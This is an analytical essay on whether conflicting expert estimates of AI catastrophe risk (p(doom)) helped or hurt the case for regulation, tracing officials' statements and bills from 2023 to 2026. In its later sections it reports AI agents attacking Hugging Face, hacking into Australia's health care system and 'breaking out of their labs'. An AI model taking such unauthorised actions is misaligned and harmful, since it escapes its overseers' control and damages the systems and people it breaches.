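By November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was under way. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control.

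VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the military commitment, so it is hard to know what either side would count as a major action or as human involvement. The commitment resembles a November 2024 understanding in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As with biological weapons, the leaders ruled out a kind of act without estimating how likely it was.

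### What binding limits would need

To limit how powerful AI systems can become, governments would have to share out obligations. Computing power is the obvious thing to count, but it has no equivalent of ozone-depleting potential, which weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. A given amount of computation counts the same whether it trains a model to read X-rays or to hack into power stations.

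Agreeing on shares would be harder still. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts the American share of computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. A freeze at current levels would leave China with a fifth of the American total. If the two countries split their combined share equally, the United States would have to give up two-fifths of its share (author's arithmetic). Neither government is likely to find the other's preferred baseline fair, and agreeing on p(doom) wouldn't settle which to use.

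Someone would also have to check compliance, but the panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

An agreed probability could still help governments decide how strict the limits should be. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% will not accept the economic cost of a long halt to AI development, while one that puts it at 20% might. The ozone negotiators also had to decide how strict to be, and they settled for partial limits that they could revise. The case for an agreed number is strongest on this question, because governments that wait for AI to produce a warning as clear as the Antarctic ozone hole may not get a chance to revise their limits.

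For now, the American government objects to binding limits for other reasons. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although he added that "we have to watch it". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He noted that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

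In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. Like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, an international ban would spare governments from negotiating quotas. But they would have to define superintelligence precisely enough to recognise when someone was building it, and they would need the inspections that the convention left out.

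## Did divergent estimates hurt or help the case on AI?

Governments can act without an agreed estimate of a risk, but AI has dozens of conflicting estimates, which could be worse than having none. A minister who hears 0.01% from one expert and 99.9% from another might conclude that nobody knows anything. She might also notice that nearly all the estimates are higher than the risk she would accept from a chemical plant.

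There is little evidence that the divergent estimates either hurt or helped the case. Single figures, especially 10%, helped get the subject into headlines and a few speeches. Officials who resisted action rarely mentioned the range of probabilities, though a British prime minister did cite disagreement among experts. By 2026 AI agents were also breaking into other organisations' computers, which gave politicians reasons to worry that were unrelated to estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

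### The two arguments

The argument that the estimates helped goes like this:

1. Politicians and journalists repeat short, concrete claims, such as "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe".
2. Most people hear one such figure at a time, so they never notice the spread.
3. Even the low estimates are higher than other risks that governments pay to reduce.
4. The disagreement therefore affects how much governments should do, but not whether they should do anything.

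The argument that they hurt starts from how people judge experts:

1. People who can't check a scientific claim judge it partly by whether experts agree.
2. AI experts disagree by factors of a thousand or more, in public.
3. Officials who would rather not act can therefore call the matter unsettled.
4. The figures also look like guesses or badges of allegiance, which makes people doubt the better evidence that the same researchers offer.

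The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI is about 50 times the level that Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable for an industrial hazard. The regulator sets that level at about a 1 in a million chance of death each year for a member of the public, and it will not normally tolerate a chance above 1 in 10,000. Between those levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. The superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. The median AI expert's 3% comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, which the regulator would not normally tolerate from a factory.

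LeCun is an exception. His comparison with asteroids implies a risk below 1 in 100 million a year, which is far too small to concern a factory inspector. But across eight billion people, a risk of 1 in 100 million would average 80 deaths a year. That is close to the 91 a year that the National Research Council attributed to asteroids, which NASA pays to search for.

So the claim holds for cheap measures such as searching for asteroids, which doesn't require halting an industry. It is much weaker for expensive measures, where the difference between 0.38% and 20% matters a great deal. It also treats the two kinds of number as interchangeable, although an official who uses 0.38% in this calculation will have to defend that figure.

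Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal commitment to the cause. The term probably began in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Since then a political live-streamer and several technology journalists have given their own figures, and an Australian rock band has named its record label p(doom) Records.

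Hinton's figure doesn't fit this explanation well. In a 2024 question session, he said his own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after allowing for people who disagreed with him. Someone advertising his allegiance would have quoted the higher number. Politicians who quote Hinton's 10–20% are therefore using a figure that already takes some account of the spread of estimates.

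### Experiments on uncertainty and disagreement

Psychologists have tested how people react to uncertain numbers, mostly on subjects other than AI. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact about a topic such as immigration or global warming. Some saw only the number, while others saw a range around it or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly among those who saw verbal warnings.

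Statisticians, and probably astronomers, can publish a range without losing much trust. This is less reassuring for AI researchers, because the spread in p(doom) comes from experts contradicting one another, whereas a range around an unemployment rate comes from one office describing the limits of its own data. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of experiments on both kinds of uncertainty found that error ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones.

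The way journalists present disagreement can make it look larger. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of economic questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. They saw less difference between questions on which nearly all the experts agreed and questions on which the experts were split, even though they had the exact tallies.

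The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes several researchers who fear extinction, along with Gary Marcus, who said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. Quoting a sceptic is good practice, but readers can't tell from it whether a twentieth of the field agrees with him or half of it. They can get a better idea from a survey result such as "51% gave at least 10%", if they trust the survey.

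In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how people respond to headlines about AI. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, and others read about immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms. But the experiments did not test whether people respond differently to a single probability than to a set of divergent estimates.

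Members of the public also don't make the decisions. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked national security professionals about high-stakes decisions. They separated the probability of an event from three aspects of the confidence behind it: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Each of the three affected the professionals' evaluations differently. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite this work, think AI forecasts do poorly on the first two. If officials react to AI as these professionals did to security problems, a 10% estimate will carry less weight when experts' estimates vary widely than when most experts accept it.

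### What officials quoted in 2023 and 2024

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, as well as Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk contained no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has put his above 80%, and Dario Amodei has put his between 10% and 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagreed with the statement but called it "admirably blunt" and preferred it to what they called a charade of quantification.

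Politicians found the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk easy to use. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in October in the speech that announced Britain's AI Safety Institute. The idea was already on his agenda before the statement appeared. Six days earlier, Downing Street had mentioned "existential threats" after he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

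Sunak then told his listeners not to lose sleep over it. He said that there was a real debate, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing anyway. In the same speech he asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. So he treated the disagreement as a reason to study AI before regulating it. This is the best evidence from 2023 that divided experts weakened the case for rules, but Sunak made the point by citing only the disagreement, without any probabilities.

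In February 2024 a House of Lords committee came closer to giving a probability. It said that existential risks almost certainly would not materialise within three years, and that they were highly likely not to materialise within ten. It wanted the government to focus more on nearer-term dangers. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a chance of roughly 80 to 90%. On that scale, the committee's wording implies a 10 to 20% chance of existential catastrophe within a decade, which is as alarming as Hubinger's figure, though the peers almost certainly meant something much lower.

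The Lords' wording is a good argument for numbers, since readers can't tell from it how worried the committee was. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, published a chart of the probabilities that 23 NATO officers assigned to such phrases, and their answers for a single phrase often differed by tens of percentage points.

Numbers can fail in the same way. Lina Khan gave 15% as an optimist's estimate when a New York Times podcast asked for her p(doom) in late 2023. She was describing her outlook, and did not use the figure to justify anything her agency did. She apparently took 15% to mean "probably fine". Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that most people have no training in using very small or very large numbers, so they sort them into rough categories.

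Witnesses before Congress tended to describe what might happen. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Two months later Amodei warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. Senators can question a claim like Amodei's by asking which steps of an attack AI makes easier and how a company would test for it, but they have much less to ask about a bare 10% estimate.

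One report for the US government did include probabilities. The State Department had commissioned Gladstone AI, a small company, to study the security risks of advanced AI. In early 2024, Gladstone warned of a possible "extinction-level" threat and recommended legal limits on computing power. It also included informal estimates from people at leading AI companies, who put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. Gladstone cautioned that these estimates were probably biased.

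The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views, and the government did not adopt the limits. Unusually, the estimates were for a period that soon ended. The year passed without such an incident, but that was the likely outcome even at 20%, so one such year could not show whether 4% or 20% was closer to the truth.

### Ten per cent in 2026

The figures reached a mass audience in September 2026, through Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's reply. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days. The post gave no probability, but Hubinger's reply put it at more than 10%, and Axios thought his support made the warning "vastly more explosive". His reply combined a number with a senior insider's authority, so it is unclear from the reaction which mattered more.

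Axios also explained why the 10% alarmed people. Researchers can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside the field compared it with the risks they accept from aeroplanes or medicines, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers that the company's next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Only three years earlier, Khan had offered a higher figure than Hubinger's as reassurance.

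By then public discussion had more or less settled on 10%, although experts still disagreed. Hinton told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable". The petition site Care2 collected more than 29,000 signatures under the title *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*. The petition says that Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030, which merges Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that published medians would similarly act as anchors for forecasters, so later estimates might move closer together without new evidence.

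This supports the view that most people hear one figure at a time. It is less clear whether hearing that figure influenced officials. The reactions below come from The Next Web, The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* and Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*.

| Official | What they cited | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders, independent | The builders' own admission that AI could threaten humanity | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development |
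| Representative Greg Casar, Democrat | The researchers' warnings | Hearings and the same ban |
| Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Resignations, models breaking out of their labs, companies racing ahead | Oversight of advanced models |
| Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | A risk he called "scary as hell" | Legislation on catastrophic risks |
| David Sacks, presidential adviser | A whistleblower's claims | A pause in Anthropic's share offering while someone investigates |
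| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | A "doom loop" of fears in "one well-written tweet" | Reliance on the market and on cooperation between industry and government |
| President Donald Trump | The danger of losing the AI race to China | To stay ahead of China |

None of these officials repeated the 10% in the remarks that the three outlets quoted, and the opponents did not mention the range of estimates. Michael could have pointed out that superforecasters put the risk of extinction far below Hubinger's figure, and Trump could have quoted LeCun. Instead, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. The range may still have made it easier for the opponents to dismiss the warning.

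Suspicion about the motives behind the numbers did more visible damage. Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing". Coxon seems to have expected this, since he told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. An insider is credible because he has seen the technology, but people also distrust him because his employer profits when it sounds powerful. Sacks's demand shows how opponents of new rules could turn the warning against the company. An independent panel's estimate would avoid this conflict of interest, though it could have other weaknesses.

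### Incidents as the rival explanation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and both companies acknowledged it that month. If officials were responding to that attack, some should have acted before Coxon's post of 8 September, and some did. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, opens by citing the "frightening" new stories about technology companies that appear nearly every day.

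Other efforts also predate the post. In July six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Reuters that a bill he was writing would cover "catastrophic risks". California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, but legislators must have drafted it well before then. The attack may not explain all of these efforts either, since bills take months to prepare and work on some of them probably began before it.

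Sanders is the most useful case because he used a probability both before and after the attack. His earlier article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, described in words a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. By June 2026 he was quoting Hinton's 10–20% estimate on social media, according to Kashmir Reader, while promoting a bill to pause construction of AI data centres. By September he wanted to ban superintelligence permanently.

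Hinton's figure stayed the same while Sanders's demands grew, so it can't explain why they grew. The attack might explain it, but so might stronger models, since OpenAI released Astra on the day he announced the ban. Hinton's figure may still help explain why Sanders first took up the subject.

He kept using expert estimates and incidents together. For a Senate briefing in September he invited Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as Common Dreams reported. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he again cited Hinton's 10–20%, but he also had a much longer list of events than he could have offered in June:

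- An OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's health care system. Sanders called this the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government.
- Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.
- Air travel, banking and email had suffered major disruptions, and a classified communications system at the National Security Agency had failed for several days.

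Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) mentions the service disruptions separately from the cyberattacks and rogue agents, so AI's role in them is unclear. Sanders said the disruptions could mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". His forecast is no better supported than Hinton's, but it concerns systems that voters use every day.

Sanders's conclusion did not depend on any of the numbers. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He also quoted Hubinger. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech* reports the quotation as the researcher's belief that AI could kill all humans, but does not include his 10% estimate.

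Common Dreams reports that before the speech, Amodei had announced a halt to the development of Anthropic's most advanced models over fears that people could lose control of the technology. A company that stops work gives up revenue, so officials have more reason to believe it than an executive who only gives a probability.

Sanders's declaration had no legal force, since only the president can declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, writes that fears about AI hackers and agents are pushing lawmakers to act. This is a reporter's judgement, and it fits Sanders's December speech and part of what Trahan said in September, but Sanders and Casar had responded to Coxon's post by citing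 the insiders' warnings. Giella also reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Offering "moderate" as an answer avoids the trouble with percentages, but pollsters can't tell whether respondents mean 1% or 30%.

### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of the estimates, someone would have to know how officials would have behaved if researchers had kept their probabilities to themselves or had all given the same one. The available comparisons are poor substitutes for that knowledge. A statement without a number preceded a summit and a new institute in Britain in 2023, while a number came before several bills and a great deal of alarm in Washington in 2026. But the two countries had different governments, and between those years AI had become far more capable and agents had begun to attack real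 targets.

Speeches are also a biased source. They record the reasons officials expect to persuade an audience, which may differ from the ones that persuaded the officials themselves. Sanders may have decided on other grounds and added Hinton's figure afterwards. The bias probably favours the argument that the estimates helped, because officials who act usually explain why. An official who saw estimates from 0.01% to 99.9%, decided that the experts were guessing and did nothing would have had no reason to mention it.

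Researchers could test part of this by showing different groups of legislators' advisers Hinton's 10–20% estimate, the full range of estimates, the 22-word statement, or an account of the Hugging Face attack, then asking each group which policies it would support. If the advisers who saw the full range supported less action than those who saw the statement, the spread probably hurts the case. But the experiment would measure opinions formed in a few minutes, whereas officials heard about AI for three years, usually from several of these sources at once.
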